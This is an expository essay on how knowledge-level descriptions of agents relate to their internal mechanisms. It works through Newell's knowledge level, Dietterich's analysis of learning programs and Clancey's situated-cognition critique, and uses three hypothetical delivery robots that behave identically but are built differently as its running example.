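# Knowledge-level descriptions of agents and their internal causal mechanisms

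## What it would mean to identify a knowledge-level description with a mechanism

A knowledge-level description explains and predicts what an agent does using only what the agent knows or believes and what it wants. The computer scientist Allen Newell (1980) named such descriptions in *The Knowledge Level*, but everybody uses them. One of his examples is the remark "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars." The speaker can predict the repair without knowing what goes on in the man's brain. A mechanism is a set of parts, such as a person's neurons and muscles or a machine's memory chips and motors, whose organised activity produces a system's behaviour. The man's knowledge and the workings of his brain both seem to account for the repair, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how the two are related. "He knows about cars" might refer to a state of the mechanism, to something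 about the man as a whole, or to nothing real at all.

### A robot and a blocked corridor

The question is easier to handle with a machine that anyone can open up. *An Autonomous Delivery Robot*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a wheeled robot that senses and avoids obstacles and carries packages, mail and coffee around an office. Suppose such a robot works in a building where two corridors run from the mailroom to the reception desk, a short one on the left and a long one on the right, and a separate passage brings the robot back. One morning builders stack crates across the short corridor. On its first round the robot turns left, meets the crates, backs out and goes the long way. For the rest of the day it turns right every time. Anyone in the building would explain this by saying that the robot wants to deliver the mail and knows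 that the short corridor is blocked.

Suppose three engineers each build such a robot, and nobody watching a day's trial with the same crates and the same mail can tell the robots apart.

The map robot stores a list of every junction and corridor in the building, with each corridor marked "open" or "blocked". When the range sensor registers the crates, the program marks the short corridor "blocked". Before each trip, another program, the planner, searches the list for the shortest route that uses only open corridors and sends the turns to the wheels.

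The circuit robot has no map and no planner. Its wiring normally makes it turn left when it detects a stripe painted on the floor at the fork. If the range sensor detects an obstacle soon after that turn, a current charges a capacitor. As long as enough charge remains, the stripe triggers a right turn instead. The charge leaks away overnight.

The table robot runs on a table that its engineer filled in beforehand. Each row pairs one possible history of sensor readings since startup with a command for the wheels. After every reading, a pointer moves to the row for the history so far, and the wheels carry out its command. Nobody could build this robot, because even with only ten possible readings and one reading a minute for eight hours, there would be 10<sup>480</sup> histories of a full day. But the table is finite because the day has a fixed length, and the comparison needs only a design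 that makes sense. Newell also considered a giant table, which would represent everything an agent knows by pairing goals and states of the world with actions. His table would have to be infinite, since an observer cannot set a limit in advance on the facts that an agent might act on.

### Looking for the knowledge inside

In the map robot, the obvious candidate is the mark beside the short corridor, though its effect on the route depends on how the planner uses it. The crates caused the mark, and if an engineer erased it, the robot would turn left again. But if the engineer left the memory untouched and rewrote the planner to treat "blocked" as "open" and "open" as "blocked", the robot would head for the crates even though the mark hadn't changed.

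Newell placed the symbol level, which consists of data structures and the processes that operate on them, below the knowledge level. He held that a piece of knowledge corresponds at the symbol level to a data structure together with the processes that extract the knowledge from it. On his reading, when programmers say that a program knows something, they mean that some structure in the program holds that knowledge and that the structure helped select the action in the way the principle of rationality requires. Under this principle, which is his law for the knowledge level, an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. The candidate mechanism in the map robot is therefore the mark plus the planner, rather than the mark alone, and the planner is equally involved in everything else the robot knows about the building.

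The capacitor in the circuit robot passes the same simple tests as the mark. The crates caused the charge, the charge causes the right turn, and draining it would send the robot left. It is less clear whether the charge is *about* the corridor. No part of it stands for the corridor or for being blocked, and "turn right at the stripe" seems to fit it as well as "the short corridor is blocked" does.

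The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a similar case in biology. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so the bacteria swim toward deeper water, away from the surface oxygen that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that an organism represents a fact when one of its subsystems is in a state that the subsystem has the function of entering only if that fact holds. By this test the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-poor water. The capacitor would likewise represent a blocked corridor, at least if the engineer put it there to charge only when the corridor is blocked. For belief, Dretske also required an integrated collection of such subsystems, acquired in part through associative learning, so he did not conclude that the bacteria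 have beliefs. The circuit robot has only one such subsystem, its capacitor, though Dretske regarded the exact point at which a creature has enough of them for belief as a matter of terminology.

The table robot is the hardest of the three cases. Only its pointer changes during the day. After the robot meets the crates, the pointer is in a row it would not otherwise have reached, but it would be in a different row if the robot had met the crates an hour later or if a single reading since then had been different. An enormous number of rows would fit the description "it knows that the short corridor is blocked", and they are alike mainly in leading to right turns at the fork. The knowledge may have been in the engineer who wrote the table, but the office staff's description of the robot still worked all day.

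### The vocabulary of the dispute

When the staff explain the robot's turns by what it knows and wants, they are using folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sets out two readings of what such talk commits people to. On the "heavy-duty" reading, the staff are committed to there being items inside the robot that have the content in question and that cause it to turn right. On the "light-duty" reading, they have no such commitment. Their talk is a handy way to predict the robot, and finding the causes is left to the engineers. Both readings are about what the talk commits people to, not about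 what is actually inside the robot, so a philosopher can accept the heavy-duty reading and still think that the items do not exist.

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a proposition (roughly, what a sentence expresses). Reports of them follow the pattern "someone believes (or hopes, or doubts) that such-and-such". For example, the robot believes that the short corridor is blocked, the receptionist hopes that it is, and the fire inspector fears that it is, so the three have different attitudes to the same proposition.

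The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting the robot by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires "taking the intentional stance" toward it. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counts any system that can be predicted this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". All three robots qualify, at least for the day of the trial. Someone can take the intentional stance and still disagree with Dennett about why it works.

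The content of a representation is what it means, and its vehicle is the physical structure that carries it. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different patterns of ink with the same content. In the map robot, the content of the mark is that the short corridor is blocked, and the vehicle is a pattern of voltages in a memory cell. Moving the list to a magnetic disk would change the vehicle but not the content. In the circuit robot, the charge is a plausible vehicle, but there is some doubt about its content. In the table robot, it is hard to find any vehicle other than the pointer and the entire table together.

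The claim that knowledge or belief is something physical can be about tokens or, more strongly, about types. The word "corridor" printed twice on a page is one type of word with two tokens, and philosophers apply the same distinction to mental states. A token identity claim concerns a single case, such as the claim that this robot's present knowledge that the short corridor is blocked is this pattern of voltages in this cell. A type identity claim says that knowing a corridor is blocked is one kind of physical state wherever it occurs. Anyone who makes the type claim about voltages in memory cells must either deny that the circuit robot knows the corridor is blocked or find some less obvious physical kind that the two machines share. Someone who makes only the token claim can accept that the knowledge is a voltage in one robot and a charge in another.

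Realisation is a looser relation than type identity. A lower-level state realises a higher-level one when it makes the higher-level description true but is not the only state that could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hard drive, which may be made of plastic or steel and may work with magnetic tape or lasers. It is a hard drive because of what it does for the computer: some prompts put it into states that later produce the right outputs in response to other prompts. Similarly, one might say that the mark and the planner realise the knowledge in the map robot, while the capacitor and its wiring realise it in the circuit robot. Described this way, knowing about the corridor need not be the same as having a charged capacitor, just as being a hard drive is not the same as being made of steel.

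A disposition is a tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when something strikes it. The glass is fragile even while it sits on the shelf, and a robot parked at its charger can be disposed to turn right at the fork. Machines that behave alike for a day can differ in their dispositions. If the builders had also stacked crates across the return passage, the map robot would have marked that passage as blocked and planned its way back along the long corridor. The circuit robot's wiring would not have steered it away from the short passage on the way back, because the charge affects only the turn at the stripe. The table robot would have managed the return trip only if its engineer had put the right commands in the rows for such a day.

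### Knowledge that may be false

Most of the philosophical literature on this question concerns belief, while computer scientists speak of knowledge. Philosophers traditionally define knowledge as justified true belief, so nobody can know something false. The difference matters less than it seems, because artificial intelligence uses the word more loosely. The section on *Representations* in the textbook that describes the delivery robot says that the knowledge level covers what an agent "knows and believes" and what its goals are, but not how it reasons. Newell wrote that his field takes all knowledge to be open to error and that, from a philosopher's standpoint, it "deals only in belief systems".

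Suppose that the builders take the crates away at noon while the robot is at the reception desk, and it goes on turning right all afternoon. An engineer might say that its knowledge is out of date, and a philosopher would say that it has a false belief. Nothing inside the robot changed when the crates were removed. If knowing required truth, no state inside the robot could be enough for knowing, because knowing would also depend on whether the crates were still in the corridor. The engineer's sense of "knowledge" doesn't require truth, so this obstacle disappears, and the question about knowledge becomes the one that philosophers ask about belief. To believe something, in their sense, is to take it to be so. This requires neither special conviction nor reflection, so most people believe that they have heads even though they seldom think about it.

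### Four possible answers

There are four possible answers to what "it knows that the short corridor is blocked" describes when it is a good description, and each treats the three robots differently.

1. It names an inner state. In the map robot this is the mark, in the setting of a planner that uses it; in a person it would be something in the brain that has the same content as the belief and helps to cause what the person does. Jerry Fodor's theory, on which such states are sentences in an inner language, is the best-known version. Whether the other two robots know anything then depends on whether they contain a state of the right sort.

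2. Inner states realise it, but it is identical with none of them. The knowledge is a higher-level state, which the mark and planner make true of one robot and the charge and wiring make true of another. Whether anything in the table robot does the same depends on what the higher-level state requires.

3. It describes a disposition or a pattern of the whole agent. What counts is how the robot acts and would act, and the parts matter only because they keep this up. Dennett's view that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, visible from the intentional stance, belongs here. The table robot can know about the corridor as well as the map robot can, provided that its table covers enough.

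4. Nothing answers to it. There are marks, charges, pointers and movements of wheels, and there is a way of talking that helps the staff to keep out of the robot's way. Strictly speaking, no robot knows that the corridor is blocked. Eliminativists extend this to people: beliefs and desires, as folk psychology conceives them, do not exist.

A person may answer differently for robots than for human beings, or for the map robot than for the table robot.

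## Newell's account of knowledge as something ascribed to an agent

Newell set out the knowledge level in August 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 1982. At the time, researchers disagreed about how programs should represent knowledge. Ron Brachman and Brian Smith had surveyed their colleagues and found no consensus on any question of substance in the eighty or so replies. Newell noticed that his field had a fairly exact idea of a representation but used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has. He therefore asked what a system has when it has knowledge. He answered that knowledge belongs to a real level of the machine's organisation, but that no part of the machine is the knowledge.

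### The levels of a computer

Engineers describe the same computer in several ways. When the map robot's program marks the short corridor "blocked", a programmer sees one symbol replace another in a list, a logic designer sees a row of bits change, and a circuit designer sees voltages rise and fall. Newell arranged these descriptions in a hierarchy, with the device level (electrons and magnetic domains) at the bottom and the circuit, logic and symbol levels above it. Each level has a medium that the system processes, components that process it, laws for combining the components, and laws that determine how the whole system behaves. At the symbol level, the medium is symbols and expressions, and the components are memories and operations. A programmer can work at this level while knowing almost nothing about circuits, although an engineer can define everything at this level using the terms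 of the level below.

Newell's knowledge level hypothesis adds a level immediately above the symbol level. Its medium is knowledge and its law of behaviour is the principle of rationality. The system at this level is an agent, which consists of a body that can act, knowledge and a set of goals. Newell called this a scientific claim, which might turn out to be anything from "dead wrong" to "slightly askew".

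The lower levels have four features in common. Their systems behave in varied ways because designers can arrange a few kinds of parts in many ways. The behaviour of the whole results from what each part does locally. A full description of the system, with its starting state and inputs, determines what it will do. The medium consists of passive physical states, such as the voltages in a memory cell, which stay as they are until a component changes them. The knowledge level has none of these features, and Newell called the four departures "surprises".

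### Predicting an agent without looking inside

In Newell's account, an agent has almost no internal structure. Every agent has the same few components, and there are no rules for building complicated agents out of them. Agents differ only in what they know, what they want and what their bodies can do. Newell defined the agent this way so that an observer could predict its behaviour without knowing anything about its internal workings.

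The prediction comes from the principle of rationality, which says that an agent selects any action it knows will lead to one of its goals. To "select" an action here means to add it to a set of candidates, from which the agent's actual action comes. Two auxiliary principles expand or narrow this set. Under the "equipotence of acceptable actions", if the agent knows that two actions both lead to a goal, it selects both. Under the "preference of joint goal satisfaction", an agent with two goals keeps only the actions selected for both.

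Suppose that both corridors are open, and that the delivery robot is in the mailroom with mail for the reception desk and an order to fetch coffee. The kitchen is off the long corridor. The robot knows of three trips it could make:

- A: take the short corridor to reception.
- B: take the long corridor to reception and pick up the coffee on the way.
- C: go to the kitchen for the coffee and come straight back.

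The goal of delivering the mail selects A and B, and the goal of fetching coffee selects B and C. Joint satisfaction leaves the intersection of the two sets:

{A, B} ∩ {B, C} = {B}

An observer can therefore predict, without using any information about lists, planners or capacitors, that the robot will take the long corridor and stop at the kitchen.

Another surprise is that the principle of rationality is a global law. It connects knowledge and goals directly to actions without specifying any process in between, whereas in a circuit the behaviour of the whole results from each component affecting its neighbours. Newell compared the principle to Fermat's principle in optics, according to which light takes the path of least time between two points. Physicists can use Fermat's principle to calculate the path even though it describes no process by which the light comes to follow it, and it is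 compatible with causal laws that do describe one. The comparison is limited because the principle of rationality includes no concept of a best action. If a robot knows two ways to reach its goal, it selects both, unless a further goal such as saving effort rules one out.

Now suppose that crates block the long corridor just beyond the kitchen and the robot knows it. Delivering the mail selects only A and fetching coffee selects only C, so the intersection is empty. The observer could add a preference between the two goals or, if the robot were unsure what its actions would lead to, probabilities and expected values, as decision theorists do. Newell thought that no series of such additions would produce a principle that always determines the action. Some formal theories of utility appear to do so, but he objected that they assign the agent a complete set of preferences that already settles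 every choice. The principle was meant to connect actions with goals through knowledge of the environment, and these theories remove that connection.

Newell used Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* to show why an agent's behavior cannot always be predicted from its knowledge. A king condemns his daughter's lover to open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman whom the lover must marry. The princess learns what is behind each door and that the woman is her chief rival. She nods toward a door and her lover goes straight to it, but the story ends without revealing what was behind it. An observer with a complete account of the princess's knowledge still could not predict which door she would choose, because her goals conflicted and there is no guarantee that a higher principle could settle the conflict.

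Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because whole ranges of behaviour, rather than a few odd cases, may be describable only at the symbol level. The princess in his example did choose, and if something in her determined that choice, an account of what she knew and wanted leaves out the cause.

### Knowledge as whatever makes the prediction work

Newell then used the principle of rationality to define knowledge. Knowledge is "whatever can be ascribed to an agent" such that an observer can compute the agent's behaviour from the principle. He admitted that this definition might seem "reverse, even perverse", since the principle itself mentions knowledge. But he treated the principle as an equation in which knowledge is the unknown, and the observer solves it by finding something to ascribe to the agent that yields its behaviour.

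Newell illustrated this with a diagram of an observer and an agent. The observer ascribes knowledge K and goals G to the agent and works out what an agent with K and G would do. The agent actually has a symbol system, S, which enables it to act as if it had K and G. The observer is also an agent. Her knowledge includes K and the fact that the agent knows K, but she too actually has a symbol system, S′, which works out what the agent would do.

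Suppose the receptionist predicts that the robot will turn right at the fork. She can do this without a theory of robots by imagining that she has mail to deliver and knows about the crates. She finds that she would turn right, and expects the robot to do the same. Newell thought that such simulation explains why the knowledge level comes so naturally to people. He concluded that the observer and the agent both rely on their symbol systems, "without there being any physical structure that is the knowledge". This surprising conclusion is the one that matters most for the relation between knowledge and mechanism, and William Clancey later built on it when he argued that people mistake observers' descriptions for mechanisms.

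### The argument from a chess position

The diagram alone doesn't establish this conclusion, because someone could reply that S simply is the agent's knowledge. Newell raised this objection himself and answered it with an argument that runs as follows:

1. If an agent can act on some truth about the world, any structure that is its knowledge must contain that truth.
2. Such a structure must therefore contain at least as much variety as the set of all the truths that the agent can respond to.
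3. Even for a single chess position, this set has no limit. Can the queen take the pawn? Can it do so next move? Can it if the bishop moves, or if the rook is ever taken?
4. So no finite structure can be the knowledge.

Newell argued that an observer at a distance cannot state in advance a limit on the propositions that the player might use, even though the player and the chessboard are both finite. He conceded that an observer with a model of the player's internal processes might be able to predict which propositions these would be, but the knowledge level leaves out those processes.

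He defends the third step by changing its meaning. It was originally a claim about how many truths the player can respond to, but his reply makes it a claim about what an observer can work out without looking inside. We can't infer from the observer's ignorance of a limit whether the player's brain contains a finite structure that produces the player's responses.

The first step is also open to doubt, because a structure can make a truth available without containing it. Suppose the map robot works in a building with 50 rooms and 60 corridors, and its list holds 60 marks, each reading "open" or "blocked". No entry records whether there is an open route from the kitchen to the archive, but the planner can compute this, as it can for all 1,225 pairs of rooms. It could also work out what would happen if other corridors closed. The 60 corridors can be open or blocked in 2<sup>60</sup> combinations,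 more than a billion billion, and the same short list and planner could handle all of them.

Newell explained the unlimited supply of truths by "the generative ability of computational systems", in which an active process works on an existing data structure. His argument therefore excludes a passive, finite list with one entry for each thing known, but not a finite list together with the processes that use it. He made the same point at the end of the address, where he said that the medium of the knowledge level exists in physical space only as "an active process of selection". He also remarked in a footnote that agents with finite knowledge are possible, though "extraordinarily limited". The robot that needs to know only which way to turn for one working day is such an agent, so in its case the argument does not exclude even the passive list.

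### What corresponds to knowledge at the symbol level

Newell held that engineers can define every level in terms of the one below, so he needed some kind of inner counterpart for each item at the knowledge level. His table matches each of these items with something at the symbol level. The right-hand column here applies these matches to the map robot.

| Knowledge level | Symbol level | In the map robot |
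|---|---|---|
| Agent | The total symbol system | All the programs and data in the robot's computer |
| Actions | Symbol systems with transducers, which connect them to the world | The routines that read the range sensor and drive the wheels |
| Knowledge | Symbol structures plus their processes | The list of corridors, plus whatever reads and uses it |
| Goals | Knowledge of goals, so again structures plus processes | The delivery order, plus whatever reads and uses it |
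| Principle of rationality | The total problem-solving process | The planner's search for a route |

Newell saw no reason to expect each row to correspond to a separate subsystem, or the agent to store everything it knows in a uniform way. He wrote that the knowledge level looks seamless from above but is probably a patchwork of interlocking structures from below, just as a baby's skin looks smooth until it is seen under a microscope.

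The table also does not explain why a mark in the list is about a corridor. Newell acknowledged that knowledge-level descriptions presuppose this "aboutness". He left the explanation to the symbol level, where symbols designate things outside the system, and to the mechanisms below it that make designation possible. A knowledge-level description therefore cannot settle whether the circuit robot's charge is about the corridor.

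The match between the levels is also only approximate. In Newell's theory, an observer who says that an agent knows certain sentences must also ascribe to it everything that follows from them. But people don't know everything that follows from what they know. Someone who has just read the axioms of geometry, for example, doesn't know every theorem. Philosophers had rejected similar proposals because of such counterexamples, but Newell accepted the counterexamples and called the knowledge level an approximation. It is useful for predicting whether a man can find his own bedroom, but not whether he will remember a telephone number he has just looked up. Cases where it fails require a theory of the symbol level.

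Newell summed up the relation between knowledge and representation in the slogan "Representation = Knowledge + Access". Two programs might encode the same facts but differ in how long they take to use a given fact in choosing an action. This difference is in access, which takes time and memory and isn't part of a knowledge-level description.

### Dietterich's test for learning

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich turned this distinction into a test in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. In ordinary speech, a program has learned if it gets faster or if it finds something out. Dietterich separated the two by asking what a program would do if it had unlimited time and memory before every action. If its behaviour would still change over time, so that an observer would have to ascribe different knowledge to it, the program learns at the knowledge level. He also asked whether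 an observer could predict the program's behaviour from the principle of rationality, and he applied both questions to three kinds of program.

One program decides whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a general theory from which it can prove the answer for any two objects, though slowly. Its trainers then show it a safe example in which the lower object is heavier. The program works out why the example is safe and derives a shortcut: stacking x on y is safe if x's volume times its density is less than y's. It then answers much faster. But with unlimited time it would have given the same answers before seeing the example, so it has learned nothing at the knowledge level. Dietterich called this symbol level learning.

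The programming language Prolog stores facts and rules and answers questions about them. Given that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it confirms that Socrates is mortal. If asked whether Homer is mortal, it answers "no", which Dietterich takes to mean that it doesn't know. More computing wouldn't help, because nothing it has stored mentions Homer. Once someone adds the fact that Homer is a man, Prolog confirms that Homer is mortal. This is learning at the knowledge level, and an observer who knows what Prolog has been given can predict its answers.

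The program ID3 infers general rules from examples. Dietterich describes a session in which it sorts objects into pretty and ugly ones. After one example, a small red square labelled "pretty", it classifies everything as pretty. After a second, a large black square labelled "ugly", it classifies red things as pretty and black things as ugly. The two examples also differ in size, so a rule that small things are pretty and large things are ugly would have fitted them equally well. The two rules disagree about a small black circle, and an observer who knew every example ID3 had been given could not predict its answer from the principle of rationality. To predict it, the observer needs to know how ID3 works at the symbol level, where it builds the smallest decision tree that fits its examples and chooses arbitrarily between colour and size.

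Training changes the structure that produces the stacking program's answers but leaves its knowledge the same, so that knowledge cannot be identical with either the slow proof procedure or the shortcut. This conclusion depends on allowing the program unlimited time, because otherwise its speed would distinguish the program before training from the program after it. With ID3, an observer can say what the program knows after each example, but must examine the mechanism to explain why it came to know that and not something else.

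Dietterich also showed that an agent's behaviour only loosely constrains what an observer may ascribe to it. He imagines an agent, Garfield, who opens a refrigerator and eats everything in it. Presumably Garfield is hungry and knows that there is food inside. But his behaviour would be just as rational if he believed that the refrigerator was about to explode and that eating the contents was the only way to stop it. Observers dismiss that explanation because it conflicts with what they know about refrigerators. Newell's definition does not rule it out for the behaviour seen so far, and to that extent what Garfield knows depends partly on the observer.

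### Whether the knowledge level really exists

Although Newell defined knowledge as something an observer ascribes to an agent, he firmly insisted that levels are real. He wrote that computer system levels "really exist, as much as anything exists", and are not just a point of view, because a level does not apply to everything. One can describe any object by its mass and ignore how it looks, but one can describe an electronic circuit as a logic circuit only if it is of a special kind, and whether it is of that kind does not depend on the observer. If the knowledge level is like this, then only some systems have one, and it is a fact about them that their behaviour follows from some body of knowledge and some goals. On this reading, Newell's definition is compatible with his claim that levels are real, because the agent's organisation determines whether an observer's ascription will work.

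Newell thought Dennett's intentional stance picked out exactly the same class of systems as the knowledge level. He praised Dennett for dropping the older assumption, which he traced to Franz Brentano, that nobody can treat a system as physical and also ascribe desires and expectations to it. But he objected that Dennett left the levels "in the eye of the beholder". Dennett's account of what makes such ascriptions true is more complicated than that phrase suggests.

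Other researchers use levels only as ways of asking questions. In the best-known scheme, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished a computational, an algorithmic and an implementational level. For the map robot, these cover the problem it solves (getting the mail to reception), the procedure it uses (searching a list of corridors) and the hardware that carries out the procedure. Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, class Marr's levels as tools of inquiry but take Newell's levels to be part of the world. They add that the two schemes can be combined, since one can ask about the purpose, the procedure and the medium at each of Newell's levels. Marr's computational level therefore differs from the knowledge level, since an analyst can describe the problem a system solves without ascribing to the system any beliefs about the crates.

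It is less clear whether the knowledge level meets Newell's own standard for reality. Dietterich points out that anyone who works backwards from finished behaviour can always find some knowledge and goals that make it rational. If that were enough, the knowledge level would apply to everything, just as mass does. Predicting new behaviour is a harder test, and ID3 fails it. This helps Newell's case because it shows that the principle of rationality does not automatically fit every system.

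The configuration level describes a computer as a set of processors, memories and switches with data flowing between them. Newell called it closer to "a pure level of abstraction than a true system level" because it lacks a full set of laws of behaviour. By his own account, the knowledge level lacks them too. He also held that real levels come with technologies that let engineers build to a specification by routine means. For the knowledge level, he wrote, a comparable way of generating rational systems was "mostly hope".

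Newell never gave up the idea that the knowledge level was not an invention. Young and West quote him as writing in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) that a system level is "a property of nature". In *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993), he complained that nobody had taken this idea seriously. Andrew Basden, who quotes the complaint in a 2001 survey of the theory's first twenty years, argues that the theory needs the idea, because levels that are distinct, irreducible and yet related must each really exist. That seems too strong, since people who use Marr's levels also treat them as distinct and related, but need not suppose they are more than ways of inquiring.

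Young and West defend a more modest realism, in which a level is real under the conditions where it works reliably. This fits Newell's examples well. The knowledge level would be real for the man walking to his bedroom but not for the same man trying to recall the telephone number. However, a level whose reality depends on the task is much less solid than one that exists "as much as anything exists".

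By the end of the 1980s Newell was also using the knowledge level as a standard for measuring machines. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, a study of their problem-solving program, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) define a system as intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system. A perfectly intelligent agent would use everything it knew in every choice, without any limit on memory or time. No physical system with bounded resources can do this over a wide enough range of goals and with a large body of knowledge. They treat generality separately, as depending on the range of goals, knowledge and interactions that a system can have. The circuit robot applies the little it knows immediately and without error, so by their definition of intelligence it may be highly intelligent within a tiny range.

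On this view, an observer learns more about an agent's mechanism from its delays and mistakes than from ideal behaviour. When a robot does exactly what its knowledge and goals require, the observer learns little about what is inside it, because very different mechanisms would produce the same behaviour.

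## Clancey's argument that observers' descriptions are mistaken for mechanisms

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that give advice in a field such as medicine by applying a large collection of rules. To write the rules, the engineers interviewed specialists and watched them work, and many came to think they were copying rules the specialists already had in their heads. The computer scientist William Clancey, who had built such programs, argued in *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989) that this was a mistake, because the rules describe how an expert behaves in a setting and not what is inside the expert.

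### From a doctor's questions to a program's rules

In *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) gave an example of how an engineer gets from behaviour to a rule. A doctor asks a patient, "When did the fever begin?" The engineer classifies this as a request for data. She notices that the doctor often asks for details about a symptom that has just come up, so she attributes to him a strategy of asking follow-up questions. Then she writes rules that make a program ask questions in a similar order. She has ignored the doctor's tone of voice, posture and gestures. Even counting the question as a separate act is her way of dividing up what he did. Clancey had written strategies of this kind into NEOMYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis.

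Engineers complained of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", as though the difficulty lay in transferring the expert's finished concepts to the computer. Clancey replied that no such finished concepts existed, and that the engineer and the expert were instead building a model, often for the first time, of how diseases develop or how circuits fail, along with a procedure for using it. The model does not need to resemble anything in the expert's brain, and one can judge it by how well it serves its purpose, for example by whether its diagnosis accounts for all the patient's symptoms.

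Clancey called the confusion behind the bottleneck a frame-of-reference problem. A machine's designer, the machine itself and someone watching it are in different positions, and a statement that is correct from one may be wrong from another. The receptionist can correctly say that the circuit robot follows the rule "if the short corridor is blocked, take the long one". But an engineer who opened the robot to look for the stored rule would find only detectors, a capacitor and some wiring.

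### The premises and a bolder leap

Clancey gave his reasons as a series of remarks, not as a formal proof. The main argument comes to this:

1. An observer makes a knowledge-level description, and what she puts in it depends on what she notices and what she wants it for.
2. The description summarises many actions over time, such as all the questions a doctor asks in a series of cases. It doesn't cover what happens inside him from moment to moment.
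3. It characterises the agent together with its surroundings. A doctor's strategy involves patients who answer and laboratories that send back results.
4. So nobody can reduce the description to mechanisms inside the agent.

He then took what he called "a much bolder leap" and claimed that a representation exists only in a form that someone can perceive, such as speech, a drawing, a computer program, or words a person says silently to herself. On this view, people who speak are not translating representations they already had inside them. None of the numbered premises is about what a brain can or cannot store, so this claim needs separate support.

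Clancey offered this argument as a reinterpretation of Newell, and he quoted Newell's remark that no physical structure is the knowledge. But Newell denied only that a passive structure could be the knowledge, and he matched knowledge with structures and processes inside the agent. When Clancey wrote that a knowledge-level description does not correspond to any structures that an agent stores and manipulates, he dropped the part of Newell's theory that connects the two levels.

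### Tennis elbow and the missing university

Clancey's best-known example is tennis elbow. Nobody can explain this complaint by examining only the player's arm, or only the racket and the court, because it comes from a long history of playing. He thought the same was true of every kind of disease and of many faults in machines. At SUMEX-AIM, a computing facility at Stanford, the first October rains used to wet the telephone lines to Santa Cruz. The wet lines flooded the computer with false control-C signals, which users normally sent to get its attention, causing crashes that replacing its circuit boards would not have prevented.

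Clancey thought that searching inside an agent for what such descriptions describe is a category mistake. He took this idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the term for treating something as though it belonged to a different logical kind from its own. A visitor makes this mistake if he sees all the colleges and then asks where the university is, because the university is the way the colleges are organised, not one more building. Clancey thought that people make the same mistake when they look for an expert's strategy among the mechanisms in her head.

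However, these two examples don't support the same conclusion. The university has no location apart from its parts, but tennis elbow is in the elbow. Clancey himself called it "an adaptation in the person". The player has an inflamed tendon, which hurts even when he lifts a kettle at home. His history of play explains how the tendon became inflamed, and the inflammation explains why lifting the kettle hurts.

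Sunburn is a similar case. Skin is sunburnt only if the sun burned it, so identical damage from a lamp would not be sunburn, and someone who examined only the skin could not tell the two apart. Yet sunburn is a condition of the skin, and it makes a shirt painful to wear even after the sun has set. A word can mention a cause outside the body and still name an inner state with its own effects. There may be no physical property that distinguishes all sunburns from all lamp burns, but each sunburn is still a patch of damaged skin. Knowledge could work the same way. Perhaps the charge in the circuit robot's capacitor counts as knowledge of a blocked corridor only because crates once stopped the robot there, but the charge is still inside the robot and makes it turn right.

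Clancey's other premises don't rule out an inner mechanism either. A cardiologist who reports that a heart valve leaks is an observer with her own instruments and purposes, and she is describing a mechanism. "That lamp comes on at dusk" summarises many evenings. The lamp may come on because it contains a light sensor or because its owner switches it on by hand, and the summary alone doesn't show which. The premises support a warning against guessing at the mechanism, but not the conclusion that there is no mechanism to find.

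### Four places where the knowledge might be

In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, Clancey (1989) compared several programs whose designers knew exactly what was in them. He called them all robots, even those that were only software, and asked where the knowledge was in each.

In a classical planner, the designer puts descriptions of the world in the robot's memory, and the program consults them to decide what to do. They may include a map, constraints on plans and strategies for making plans. The map robot is an example. People who watch it say it knows its way around the building, and an engineer can print out the map.

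Stanley Rosenschein put the knowledge in the designer's specification. The designer formally specifies how the machine's internal states should vary with conditions outside it, then compiles this specification, or automatically translates it, into a digital circuit. The finished machine contains the circuit and its changing states but no descriptions of the world. Observers would describe such robots as searching, tracking or avoiding. If the circuit robot's engineer had worked in this way, the sentence "the capacitor holds a charge only when the short corridor is blocked" would appear in her design documents but not in the robot.

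Rodney Brooks built mobile robots on similar lines, but without first specifying what their states should correspond to. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993), a critique of this line of research, describes one of them. Every second, its sonars measure the distances to nearby objects. One circuit stops the robot if something is straight ahead. Another adds up the readings as though each object were pushing the robot away, and a third turns the robot in the direction of the combined push. Above these circuits, a second layer makes the robot wander and a third layer makes it explore, and higher layers can override lower ones. An observer sees the robot set off for a distant part of the office and avoid the furniture on the way, but the robot has no central, lasting map of the office.

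Philip Agre regarded knowledge as the capacity to maintain a relation with the environment. With David Chapman, he wrote Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. Pengi contains rules such as "when you are being chased, run away", and labels such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me". These labels are indexical, like the words "here" and "this", because what they refer to depends on the situation in which the program uses them. In a passage that Vera and Simon quote, Agre and Chapman wrote that people naturally explain a player's apparent purposefulness by its models, reasoning and plans. But Pengi makes no plans and has no overall map of the maze. Clancey conceded that Agre's programs might not differ fundamentally from conventional ones. He thought the important claim was that every representation, like Pengi's labels, depends on the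 position and activity of whoever uses it.

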